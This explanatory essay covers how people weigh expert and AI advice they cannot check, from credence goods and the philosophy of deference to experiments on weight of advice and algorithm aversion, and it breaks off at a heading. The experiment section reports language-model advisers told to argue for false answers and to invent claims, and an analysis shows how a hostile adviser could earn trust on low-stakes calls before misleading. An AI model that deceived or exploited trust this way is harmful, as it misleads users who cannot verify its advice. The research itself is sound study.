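# Human uptake of expert advice that recipients cannot verify

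## What it means to receive advice you cannot check

Uptake of advice is the extent to which a person's decision follows someone else's recommendation. The adviser often knows far more than the recipient, who decides whether to act. The recipient then often cannot verify the recommendation, which would mean establishing that it is right before acting and without relying on trust in the adviser. Patients face this problem with surgeons, ministers with economists, and car owners with mechanics. Designers of artificial intelligence face a version of it too, because a system that is allowed only to advise has no effect until a person, possibly less capable than the system, accepts its advice.

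A patient arrives at a hospital with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. The surgeon suspects appendicitis and recommends removing her appendix that night. Mandell, in *A clinical trial and another clinical practice bites the dust* (2022), recalls being trained that doctors admitted a patient with possible appendicitis, and no other explanation for the symptoms, expecting to operate. The patient could not have made the diagnosis herself and has no way to test it before she signs the consent form. She understands only some of the surgeon's reasons. If she agrees and recovers, she still does not know whether she needed the operation. As Emons (1997) remarks in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, a patient does just as well after an unnecessary appendectomy, much as a car runs normally on brake shoes that a mechanic replaced too early.

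### Four things a recipient may lack

Her ignorance has four parts, which do not always occur together. The first is that she cannot produce the answer herself. This is true of nearly everyone who seeks advice, since otherwise they would have little reason to ask. It does not by itself force them to take the adviser's word. Someone who could never work out the combination of a safe can still try the one an adviser supplies, even with no idea how the adviser found it. So a person can check an answer before relying on it without understanding the reasons for it.

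The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, writes that he might understand studies of how mass media affect voters but is not competent to judge their merits, and that he cannot even read the articles behind his belief in relativity physics. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, names both conditions. He calls a statement semantically esoteric for a novice who does not understand it, and epistemically esoteric for a novice who understands it but cannot assess whether it is true.

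Learning afterwards whether the advice was right (ground-truth feedback) is a separate matter. Goldman gives the example of a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. An ordinary person in 2000 could only guess whether this was true, but anyone there on the day will be able to check by looking up. Such feedback comes too late for the decision at hand, but it helps the recipient judge whom to believe next time.

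Economists use the term credence goods for goods whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use. Darby and Karni introduced the category in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), adding to Phillip Nelson's 1970 classification of goods by when the buyer learns their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) illustrates Nelson's classification with clothes, which shoppers inspect before buying, and wine, which they judge by drinking it. Karni later gave a more exact account with Chiu in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (2020), in which the customer can typically judge afterwards whether a service was sufficient to solve the problem, but not whether it was necessary.

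Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish undertreatment, where the customer needs an elaborate intervention and gets a simple one, from overtreatment, where the customer needs a simple intervention and gets an elaborate one. Undertreatment is easier to detect because the patient still has the pain, while an overtreated patient notices nothing wrong. But pain is an unreliable sign of poor treatment. Emons points out that a wisdom tooth can start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last checkup, so a toothache does not prove that the dentist neglected anything.

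The size of the problem is hard to measure because recipients cannot check the advice they get. One indirect approach compares people who can judge a surgeon's advice with people who cannot. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person's probability of having one of seven major operations was a third higher than that of a physician or a member of a physician's family. Chiu and Karni cite a similar gap in the canton of Ticino as a sign that better-informed patients receive less unnecessary surgery. That reading is plausible, but the comparison alone cannot establish it, because doctors and their families may be healthier or may turn down operations that would have helped them.

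### Trusting someone else's reasons

Hardwig thinks it is reasonable for the patient to take the surgeon's word. In his formula, person B (here, the patient) has good reasons to believe that person A (the surgeon) has good reasons to believe some proposition. B's reasons are that A has the training and has carried out the necessary inquiry. These reasons are not evidence for the proposition, because the case for appendicitis is no stronger after the patient finds out what the surgeon knows than it was before. Hardwig still counts the patient's belief as rational. Otherwise, he argues, people's beliefs would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew, since no individual can gather more than a small part of the relevant evidence.

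Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics article with 99 authors, who had isolated 47 events of interest from a vast number of photographs. He writes that many of them would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the article.

Hardwig then makes a stronger claim, that rationality "sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". The patient may raise objections, but only someone with the surgeon's competence can tell whether they are any good, and she may have to drop one that still seems good to her. In his view, she also should not read up on her condition and then diagnose herself. He makes an exception for doubts about the expert's honesty or independence, since the surgeon may have an interest in the outcome, be lying, or be covering for colleagues. He also grants that when experts disagree and a layman cannot rank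 them, he must suspend belief or choose on some nonrational basis.

### Choosing between experts

That concession matters a good deal, because people often do hear from more than one expert. Suppose a second doctor tells the patient to take antibiotics and wait. She could try to settle the medical question herself, or she could try to work out which doctor is more reliable. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) lays out these two routes and judges the first extremely unpromising, given the edge that training confers. Goldman takes the second route, and lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

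- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals of the experts by further experts, including formal credentials;
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases;
- their past track records.

Experts' arguments give a novice limited help, because the novice cannot assess most of the premises. Goldman thinks a novice can still learn something from how a debate goes. If one doctor answers every point the other makes, and the other never manages to reply, a listener who cannot assess any of the answers still has some evidence that the first doctor knows more. Goldman puts less trust in speed and polish, because a speaker can be coached in both.

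Goldman argues that a second expert's agreement with a first adds support for a hypothesis only if the second is more likely to agree when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. A disciple who repeats whatever a guru believes adds no support, and neither does someone who follows the first expert 80% of the time regardless of the truth. Goldman adds that people in one field commonly draw on the same third parties, so a novice cannot assume their views are independent and often has no warrant for siding with a modest majority. Credentials have some of the same problem, because a field's established authorities award them to people who have mastered what those authorities regard as fundamental.

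Experts' interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may choose to sponsor studies of their more promising drugs, but a patient choosing between two reports would be right to consider who sponsored each one.

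Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because anyone may later be able to assess a statement that only experts can assess today. A car owner who could not have named the fault can see that the engine now starts, and a mechanic who repeatedly picks the right repair from countless possible ones is unlikely to be guessing. But this method needs feedback, which credence goods do not provide. A surgeon who removes healthy appendixes will have a long list of patients who recovered. A pathologist who examines the organs could expose the pattern, but the patient would then be relying on the pathologist. Hardwig points out more generally that consulting experts about other experts extends a person's dependence without ending it.

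### What selective acceptance gains and loses

How much any of this judgment is worth depends on how good the adviser is, how good the recipient is, and how well the recipient can tell right advice from wrong. Let the adviser be right 90% of the time and the recipient, deciding alone, 60%, with independent errors. The recipient accepts a share *a* of the right advice and a share *b* of the wrong advice, and after rejecting advice acts on their own answer. An *a* below 1 is underreliance, and a *b* above 0 is overreliance. (For numerical estimates, where people can move part of the way toward the advice, psychologists use a graded measure called weight of advice.)

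| Adviser | Recipient alone | How often | Final decision is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54 | Always |
| Right | Wrong | 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36 | If the recipient accepts (share *a*) |
| Wrong | Right | 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06 | If the recipient rejects (share 1 − *b*) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04 | Never |

Adding the rows gives 0.54 + 0.36*a* + 0.06(1 − *b*), or

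final accuracy = 0.60 + 0.36*a* − 0.06*b*.

A recipient who ignores the adviser gets 60% of answers right. One who always follows the advice gets 90%, and one who could always tell right advice from wrong would get 96%. A recipient who accepts 80% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong gets 0.60 + 0.288 − 0.018, or 87%. This recipient rejects most of the wrong advice but still does worse than one who always follows it.

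Good advice that the recipient would have missed comes up six times as often as bad advice that the recipient would have improved on (0.36 against 0.06). To beat blind following, final accuracy must exceed 0.90, which rearranges to

1 − *a* < (1 − *b*) / 6.

To do better than a blind follower, the recipient must reject right advice at less than a sixth of the rate at which they reject wrong advice. Even someone who rejects all wrong advice (*b* = 0) does worse than the blind follower if they reject more than a sixth of the right advice. If they accept 30% of the wrong advice (*b* = 0.3), the limit drops to about 12%.

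The figure of one sixth is the recipient's odds of being right, 1.5 to 1, divided by the adviser's, 9 to 1. The fraction shrinks as the adviser becomes more accurate, leaving less room for the recipient's discretion. For an adviser who is right 99% of the time it is 1/66, so a recipient who rejects even 2% of the right advice would do better to accept everything the adviser says.

In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi cites evidence that expert judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices. Where that holds, and expert and novice are both right 60% of the time, the formula becomes 0.60 + 0.24(*a* − *b*). Following advice blindly then gains nothing, and advice helps only a recipient who can tell good advice from bad. Hardwig's case for deference therefore requires experts to be more accurate than novices, and whether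 they are must be established by evidence about the field in question.

Independence is a strong assumption. A textbook-looking pain with an unusual cause may fool surgeon and patient alike. Write *j* for the probability that both are wrong, which is 0.04 under independence. The formula generalizes to 0.60 + (0.40 − *j*)*a* − (0.10 − *j*)*b*. Following blindly yields 90% whatever *j* is, but the value of selection changes:

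| Both wrong (*j*) | Perfect selection | *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.3 | Right advice one can reject, at most, before blind following wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 89% | 1/4 |
| 0.04 (independent) | 96% | 87% | 1/6 |
| 0.07 | 93% | 85.5% | 1/11 |
| 0.10 | 90% | 84% | None |

In the bottom row, the adviser errs only where the recipient errs too, so rejecting advice can never help. Overlapping errors also change what the recipient can infer from agreement. On a yes-or-no question with independent errors, an adviser who agrees with the recipient's hunch is right 93% of the time. With fully overlapping errors, the figure is 86%, lower than the adviser's overall 90%, because the two always agree when the adviser is wrong but only two times in three when the adviser is right. This is Goldman's test for a second expert, with the recipient as Y.

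A hostile adviser, one whose aims run against the recipient's, disrupts the calculation more because it can choose where to be wrong. It can place its errors where the recipient is likely to accept them, which pushes *b* toward 1, and where the stakes are highest, which a count of right decisions does not measure. Suppose it gives wrong advice on 10% of decisions, and a mistake on those does *K* units of harm, while a mistake on any other decision does 1. Following the adviser blindly then does 0.10*K* units of harm per decision on average. Ignoring it does 0.36 + 0.04*K*, since the recipient alone errs 40% of the time on both kinds of decision. If *K* is greater than 6, the recipient does better to ignore the adviser, even though it is right 90% of the time. A good track record is no protection, since the adviser can earn it on low-stakes decisions. The recipient also cannot always tell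 when to worry. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what a layperson should do when any of the experts may have non-aligned interests and nobody can say which, and he suspects that this is the usual situation.

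## How much weight people give advice, and how they learn whom to trust

People who cannot check advice still have to decide how far to follow it. Psychologists study that decision with an experiment that they call the judge-adviser system, in which the "judge" is the recipient. It usually has three steps:

1. The recipient estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities.
2. The experimenter shows the recipient an adviser's estimate.
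3. The recipient gives a final estimate, sometimes with a payment for accuracy.

Because recipients commit themselves before they see the advice, the experimenter can measure how far it moved them. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

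Someone who first estimates 400 km, hears 500 km from an adviser and settles on 430 km has moved 30% of the way to the advice, which gives the advice a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and a weight of 1 means adopting it. The weight is undefined if the advice matches the recipient's first estimate, because there is no gap between the two.

### The best weight

To say whether a weight of 0.3 is too low, one needs to know what the right weight would have been. Suppose that neither person tends to guess too high or too low, and that their errors are independent. Write s_own² for the variance of the recipient's errors and s_adviser² for the variance of the adviser's. A recipient who gives the advice weight *w* ends up with (1 − *w*) of their own error plus *w* of the adviser's. With independent errors the cross term averages out to zero, so the expected squared error is

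(1 − *w*)² s_own² + *w*² s_adviser².

Its slope is −2(1 − *w*) s_own² + 2*w* s_adviser², which is zero at

best weight = s_own² / (s_own² + s_adviser²).

If the adviser and recipient are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice is 0.5, a plain average. If the adviser's typical error is half the recipient's, s_own² is four times s_adviser², and the best weight is 0.8. The table gives the expected squared error for several weights, with the more accurate person's error variance set at 1.

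| Weight of advice | Adviser's typical error is half the recipient's | Equal errors | Adviser's typical error is double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore) | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 2.60 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 0.32 | 1.95 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| 0.37 | 1.72 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| 0.48 | 1.31 | 0.50 | 1.19 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 2.60 |
| 1 (copy) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

Even an adviser who is twice as far off as the recipient deserves some weight, because independent errors partly cancel. With a much better adviser, however, giving the two opinions roughly equal weight is worse than copying the adviser. A weight of 0.48 on the advice leaves a squared error of 1.31, compared with 1.00 for copying. To beat copying in that column, a recipient must give the advice a weight above 0.6.

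If the recipient's errors overlap with those of a better adviser, the advice deserves more weight. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the best weight in the first column rises from 0.8 to 1, and the recipient's own estimate no longer improves accuracy.

### What people do

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Recipients moved their estimates 32% of the way toward the advice when the experimenters' description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it was favorable. Neutral descriptions typically presented the adviser as another participant, while favorable ones might say the advice came from an expert or was an average of many earlier estimates. The description was the only factor that independently predicted the overall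 weight people gave advice. Age, gender and the individualism of the recipients' culture had no effect.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out how accurate an adviser would have to be for a given weight to be right. A weight of 37% suits an adviser whose typical error is about 30% larger than the recipient's, so it is too low for a fellow participant, who on average is just as accurate. A weight of 48% suits an adviser very slightly less accurate than the recipient, so it is too low for a real expert. But some of the advisers whom experimenters presented as experts may have been no better than the recipients. The pooled figures make it likely that people underuse good advice, but they are not enough to work out how much accuracy people lose, which depends on how good each adviser was.

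Averages can also mislead because a mean weight of 0.48 could come from a group in which everyone moves about halfway to the advice, or from one in which 48% of people adopt it outright and 52% ignore it. With the good adviser in the table, the first group has an expected squared error of 1.31, while the second has 0.48 × 1 + 0.52 × 4, or 2.56. For any given mean weight, more variation between people increases the expected error. The two groups also need different remedies. In the first, moving everyone from 0.48 to 0.8 means convincing people who already half believe the adviser. In the second, the adopters are already close to the best they can do, and nearly all the avoidable error comes from the people who ignored the advice. When there are only two options, people can't move halfway, so everyone either adopts the advice or ignores it.

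Professionals, too, sometimes give advice little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that giving radiologists an AI system's predictions did not improve their performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight.

### Bias or caution

Psychologists call this habit egocentric discounting, and most reviews treat it as a mistake. One common explanation is that people can see their own reasons but not the adviser's, so their own estimate seems better supported than it is. If so, discounting should be strongest for advice that recipients cannot verify, because the adviser's reasons are then hardest to see. Bailey and colleagues also mention people's desire for autonomy and a good opinion of themselves.

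The psychologist Matt Jaquiery, by contrast, regards discounting as sensible caution. The formula assumes an honest, unbiased adviser, and most people have met advisers who were dishonest and biased. If the good adviser, with a typical error of 1 against the recipient's 2, gives one piece of advice in 20 that is off by 10, through carelessness or malice, the average squared error of the advice rises from 1 to 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100, or 5.95. The best weight then falls from 0.8 to 4 / 9.95, or 0.40, which is close to the weight people give an adviser they know little about.

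This defense is weakened by the fact that terrible advice is usually easy to spot. Advice that is off by 10 will usually land far from the recipient's own estimate, while honest advice usually lands within a few units. A careful recipient could therefore give ordinary advice nearly full weight and reject the outliers, instead of discounting everything. Discounting all advice makes more sense when the bias is small and steady, as with a salesman who always rounds up. If the adviser is biased by 2, which is also the size of the recipient's own typical error, the best weight is 0.44, and no single piece of advice looks suspicious.

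Both accounts fit the rise from 32% to 48% as descriptions improve. Caution should decrease once an adviser has proved reliable and increase once an adviser has proved unreliable, whereas a fixed preference for one's own opinion would not change in either case. Evidence on whether people can learn whom to trust would therefore help distinguish the two accounts.

### Learning from right answers

Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In most conditions the adviser was a language model told to argue for an assigned answer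 and allowed to make things up.

The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. A "helpful" adviser argued for the right answer in all four, a "mixed" one in two, and an "unhelpful" one in none. The adviser agreed with the participant's first answer in two of the four and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed. The table shows how often participants then switched to the adviser's answer.

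| Experiment | Adviser | Right answers shown? | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI, conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | AI, conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | AI, conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | AI, conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | AI, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | AI, one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
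| 4 | AI, conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Human, conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In experiment 1, 123 students saw the right answer after every conversation and came to trust the helpful adviser more than the unhelpful one. The unhelpful adviser was wrong on the first four questions but still persuaded 61% of them to change their answer to the fifth, partly because they had been least sure about that question, with an average confidence of 21%. The adviser's answer to it was right for about half of them, and the conversations did not improve their accuracy, which went from 51% to 47%.

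Experiment 2 repeated this with 128 students, without showing them the right answers. The differences vanished, and an adviser that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had been right every time. Participants did notice some difference in accuracy, but they didn't act on it. On a seven-point scale of how often the adviser had said something incorrect, they gave the helpful one 3.0 and the other two 4.0.

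The two experiments took place at different times, so the difference might have come from differences between their participants. Experiment 3 avoided this problem by randomly assigning 420 students to see the right answers or not. It was also a harder test of persuasion, because the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The pattern held. Among students who saw the right answers, 67% gave in to the adviser with the good record and 21% to the one with the bad record. Among those who didn't see them, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be chance.

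Everyone who gave in during experiment 3 abandoned a correct answer. Participants who had seen the helpful adviser get four questions right gave in more often (67%) than participants who had the same adviser but never learned that it was right (38%). Feedback taught people to trust a reliable adviser, but such an adviser can later exploit that trust.

Half of the participants in Experiment 3 received only a statement of the answer, without a conversation. They switched 17% of the time, compared with 42% for those who had a conversation. This may help to reconcile these results with the low weights in the meta-analysis. A fluent partner who answers objections is much harder to resist than a bare number from a stranger, particularly for someone who was unsure to begin with.

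In experiment 4, paid participants from an online panel talked either to an AI or to another participant, and all of them saw the right answers. Across all five conversations, they ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. A good record helped the AI a great deal but made no clear difference for the humans. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine to be more consistent, or that the human advisers could not explain even the right answers convincingly. The transcripts support the second explanation. When arguing for a true answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, including one claim that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The AI made false statements in about 5%.

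Trust in the AI advisers mostly started high and fell when errors came to light. Cautious recipients would not behave this way, so the pattern is evidence against the idea that people give advice little weight because they are generally wary of it. Experiment 4 is a partial exception. The AI's success there rose from 74% in first conversations to 90% after a good record, although the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data.

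### Telling good advice from bad on the spot

People might not need a track record if they could recognize a good argument. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which an adviser with a good record was no more likely than any other to be arguing for the truth. When adviser and recipient disagreed, AI advisers persuaded the recipient 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% of the time when arguing for a falsehood. These are the shares *a* and *b* from the previous section, since exactly one side is right when two people disagree on a two-option question. If the adviser is right 90% of the time and the recipient 60%, the recipient's final accuracy is 0.60 + 0.36 × 0.81 − 0.06 × 0.71, or about 85%, compared with 90% from always following the adviser.

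The ten-point gap depended heavily on how sure people were beforehand. At 50% confidence the estimated advantage of the truth was about one point, and at 90% it was about 17. Nearly all of the gap came from people who were confident and correct and who resisted a false argument, so the people who could tell good advice from bad were mostly those who needed advice least. People also had trouble working out why an adviser was wrong. In experiment 1, the unhelpful adviser had orders to mislead participants, but they rated this explanation and honest mistakes about equally likely.

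### Agreement and confidence as substitutes

Earlier studies had found that people can sometimes judge an adviser without learning the right answers. Jones and colleagues describe an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger from 2000, in which participants guessed the dates of historical events and received an adviser's best guess along with a range. The participants learned which advisers were good, and could have done so in several ways. A range as wide as 1100 to 2020 suggests that the adviser doesn't know the date. Anyone who knows a little history would recognize that 1450 is far too early for the signing of the US Constitution, and a closer guess, such as 1778, could jog their memory.

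In a 2021 study by Pescetelli and Yeung, the useful signal was how confident the adviser sounded when agreeing with the participant. This works because a recipient who is usually right can treat agreement as a rough stand-in for the truth. If a recipient is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, an independent adviser who is also right 90% of the time will agree with them on 82% of questions, and one who is guessing will agree on 50%. The recipient can quickly tell the two advisers apart. If the recipient is right only 60% of the time, the rates are 58% and 50%, and telling the advisers apart takes many more questions. If the recipient is right half the time, both advisers agree with them half the time, so agreement gives no information about which adviser is better.

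An adviser's stated confidence is informative if the adviser is more confident when right than when wrong. A recipient can then give more weight to an adviser who is confident on questions where the recipient has good reason to agree. Confidence doesn't help the recipient judge an adviser who sounds certain about everything. Judging advisers by agreement also rewards those who share the recipient's mistakes, so the recipient can grow steadily more trusting of an adviser who is wrong in the same ways.

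Jones and colleagues designed their study so that participants could not judge the adviser by how often it agreed with them. Participants had been wrong on half of the first four questions, and the adviser agreed with them exactly half the time whatever its record. The failure to learn in experiment 2 is therefore what we should expect when recipients know too little for agreement to show whether an adviser is accurate. People who know a subject reasonably well may do better.

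### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A recipient who can judge neither the question nor the adviser can also decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether advice makes people less willing to do so. In five experiments, 3,132 participants received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the study's AI model would get them wrong, and it almost always did.

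In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication with prewritten wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. The next experiment added confidence ratings. With AI, confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

The researchers then paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining to answer. These incentives made people consult the AI a little less and raised their accuracy. Even with a reminder of the stakes before every question, participants with AI declined only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it. In the last experiment, the advice appeared whether or not people wanted it, and the rates were similar (7% and 39%).

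The drop in accuracy is weak evidence about AI advice in general, because the researchers built the errors in. Several stronger models often answered the same questions correctly, apart from the hardest one. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the errors make the design informative, because sensible reliance on a good tool cannot explain the drop in "I don't know" answers. The tool was indeed unreliable, but participants had no way of knowing that and received no feedback to correct them. With these payments, answering was worthwhile for anyone who thought they were more than 50% likely to be right, and someone whose experience of AI had been good could reasonably have thought so.

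Even without AI advice, people answered too often. In the first paid experiment, those without AI declined to answer 21% of the time, although their average confidence was 38 and they got only about a third right. They would have kept more money by declining more often. AI advice made this tendency much worse by making people feel that they knew the answer.

### An adviser that sometimes stays silent

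If always giving an answer encourages people to rely on an adviser too readily, one remedy is for the adviser to sometimes withhold advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions. One group received AI advice on every decision. The other group was told that the AI would advise only when it judged that its advice would help, and it then withheld advice on two decisions that the researchers picked at random from the middle four. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured acceptance. The advice was always sound, and participants never learned whether they had been right.

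The effect depended on how expert people thought they were. Among the 30% who rated their own financial skill highest, silence raised later acceptance from 38% to 53%. Among everyone else, acceptance fell from 73% to 68%, which could be due to chance. People's actual accuracy made no difference to the effect.

Occasional silence seems to have prevented a decline in trust rather than created new trust. When self-described experts had started with a poor choice, their acceptance of advice fell from 57% to 41% over the session if the advice was constant, but went from 61% to 67% if there was occasional silence. So people who saw only good advice, and had no way of knowing it was good, became less likely to take it.

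Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of weighing one recommendation after another. Self-described experts reported less mental strain when the AI was sometimes silent (2.1 against 2.6 on a five-point scale). But the researchers estimate that the reduction in strain accounts for only about 2 percentage points of a 15-point difference, leaving most of the effect unexplained. Also, where the selective AI was silent, the constant one recommended a different good option, even to people who had already chosen well, so the comparison is not purely between advice and silence. The researchers found no sign that these disagreements caused the decline, though the group of self-described experts was small (115 people).

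### When only some outcomes come to light

In these experiments people saw either every right answer or none. Professionals often see only some, depending on what they decide. A doctor learns whether a patient had the disease if she orders a biopsy, but she may never learn this if she sends the patient home. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) presents a mathematical model of a doctor in this position, who works with a diagnostic machine and tries to learn whether it is better than she is.

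In the model, the machine is either better or worse than the doctor, and the doctor starts with some belief about which it is. For each patient she forms her own opinion, sees the machine's, and orders a biopsy if the combined probability of disease is high enough. After a biopsy she updates her belief about the machine by Bayes' rule. Without one she leaves her belief unchanged, which De Véricourt and Gurkan call verification bias.

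To see what goes wrong, suppose a better machine gives the correct reading for 90% of patients and a worse one for 70%, whether the patients are sick or healthy. Suppose also that 100 in every 1,000 patients have the disease, and that the doctor currently trusts the machine enough to order a biopsy for every patient it flags and for no one else.

| Per 1,000 patients | Better machine | Worse machine | Does the doctor find out? |
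|---|---|---|---|
| Sick and flagged | 90 | 70 | Yes |
| Healthy and flagged | 90 | 270 | Yes |
| Sick and not flagged | 10 | 30 | No |
| Healthy and not flagged | 810 | 630 | No |

Each time a biopsy confirms a flag, the odds that the doctor has the better machine rise by a factor of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. Each time a biopsy finds nothing, they fall by a factor of 0.3/0.1, or 3, so one false alarm cancels about 4.4 confirmed flags. Because so few patients are sick, even the better machine produces as many false alarms as confirmed flags. The doctor therefore loses faith in it, since she never counts the 810 healthy patients it correctly did not flag.

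As her trust falls, she goes back to her own judgment and orders biopsies for the patients who worry her. The machine did not flag some of these patients, so she now sees its correct negatives as well as its false alarms. This fuller evidence favors the better machine, and her trust recovers until she again defers to it and its false alarms start to lower her trust again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that below a certain prevalence of disease this cycle never ends, so the doctor keeps overruling the better machine from time to time without ever dismissing it for good. With the accuracies above, that threshold is about 33%.

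If the disease is common, the doctor may instead come to trust the worse type of machine. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients are sick and the machine is the worse type. It flags 560 of the sick patients and 60 of the healthy ones. That is more than nine confirmed flags for each false alarm, well above the 4.4 needed for a doctor who trusts the machine to trust it more. She sends home the 240 sick patients it missed and never learns their outcomes. When prevalence is above about 65%, she may discover that the machine is the worse type or stay permanently convinced that it is the better one, depending on chance in the early cases. Between 33% and 65%, she eventually identifies the machine's type correctly, whichever it is.

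The doctor in this model overrules a better machine year after year because of the set of cases she gets to see. An observer might well mistake this for an aversion to algorithms, though she has no dislike of machines.

The result depends on the doctor ignoring the patients she did not biopsy, but she could learn from them too. In the first example, a worse machine would have flagged 340 patients and the better one flags only 180, so she could judge the machine partly by how many patients it flags. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that a doctor who draws every available inference from the unverified cases eventually learns the truth, as does one who sees every patient's outcome. Few doctors are likely to make all those inferences in their heads, but a hospital could come closer to seeing every outcome by following up a random sample of the patients nobody biopsied.

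## Whether it matters that the adviser is an algorithm

Psychologists have long suspected that real experts, unlike the doctor in that model, dislike machines. The suspicion goes back to Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared experts' judgments with fixed formulas that combined the facts of a case to forecast outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations. Across 20 studies, simple formulas generally matched or beat the experts. A later review of 136 studies, cited in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), found that formulas had an average advantage of 10%.

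Experts who heard about Meehl's results were skeptical. In 2009, Vrieze and Grove surveyed 183 clinical psychologists and found that only 31% used algorithms when making clinical predictions. But some of the others may have lacked a suitable formula or the training to use one, so the survey does not prove that they disliked algorithms.

Algorithm aversion means giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. Algorithm appreciation is the opposite. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) point out that people use the term "aversion" whether the algorithm is better than the human, worse, or of unknown quality. Preferring the human looks like a mistake only if the algorithm is better. It also matters whether researchers ask people which adviser they like or observe whose advice they follow when money is at stake.

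### Abandoning a better model

In the first of Dietvorst and colleagues' five studies, 361 people played the part of business school admissions officers. They saw facts about past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted each applicant's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Before making ten forecasts for money, participants had to choose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine all ten payments.

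One group made this choice with no practice. The other groups first went through 15 cases and learned the right answer to each. Depending on the group, they saw how accurate their own forecasts were, how accurate the model's were, or both.

Among participants who saw both the model's results and their own, the model's forecasts were off by 23 percentiles on average and their own by 27. Yet these participants were less likely to bet on the model than people who had not seen it perform. The published test statistics imply a difference of roughly 40 percentage points. Even those who had seen the model beat them were less likely to bet on it. Betting on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on their own forecasts.

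In another study, participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. Seeing the model perform still made people less likely to choose it, by a little under 25 points, so they were not only defending their own judgment. The drop was only about 15 points in two further studies, which asked people to rank US states by the number of departing airline passengers, a task on which human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. A large advantage in accuracy may partly make up for visible mistakes, although these two studies also used different participants.

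The larger airline study, with 1,036 people, also asked what they believed.

| | People who saw no forecasts | People who saw both kinds | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the model would rank perfectly, of 50 | 30.4 | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| States they would rank perfectly themselves | 16.7 | 8.6 | 2.2 |
| Model's average error, in ranks | 5.1 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Their own average error, in ranks | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
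| Confidence in the model (1 to 5) | 3.75 | 3.36 | – |
| Confidence in themselves (1 to 5) | 2.92 | 2.90 | – |

Practice roughly halved the number of perfect forecasts people expected from either the model or the human, but it lowered their confidence only in the model. On average, people who had seen both forecast still thought the model's errors were smaller than their own, but many bet on themselves. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. So people can be less willing to rely on an algorithm than their statements about its accuracy suggest.

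### Letting people adjust the answer

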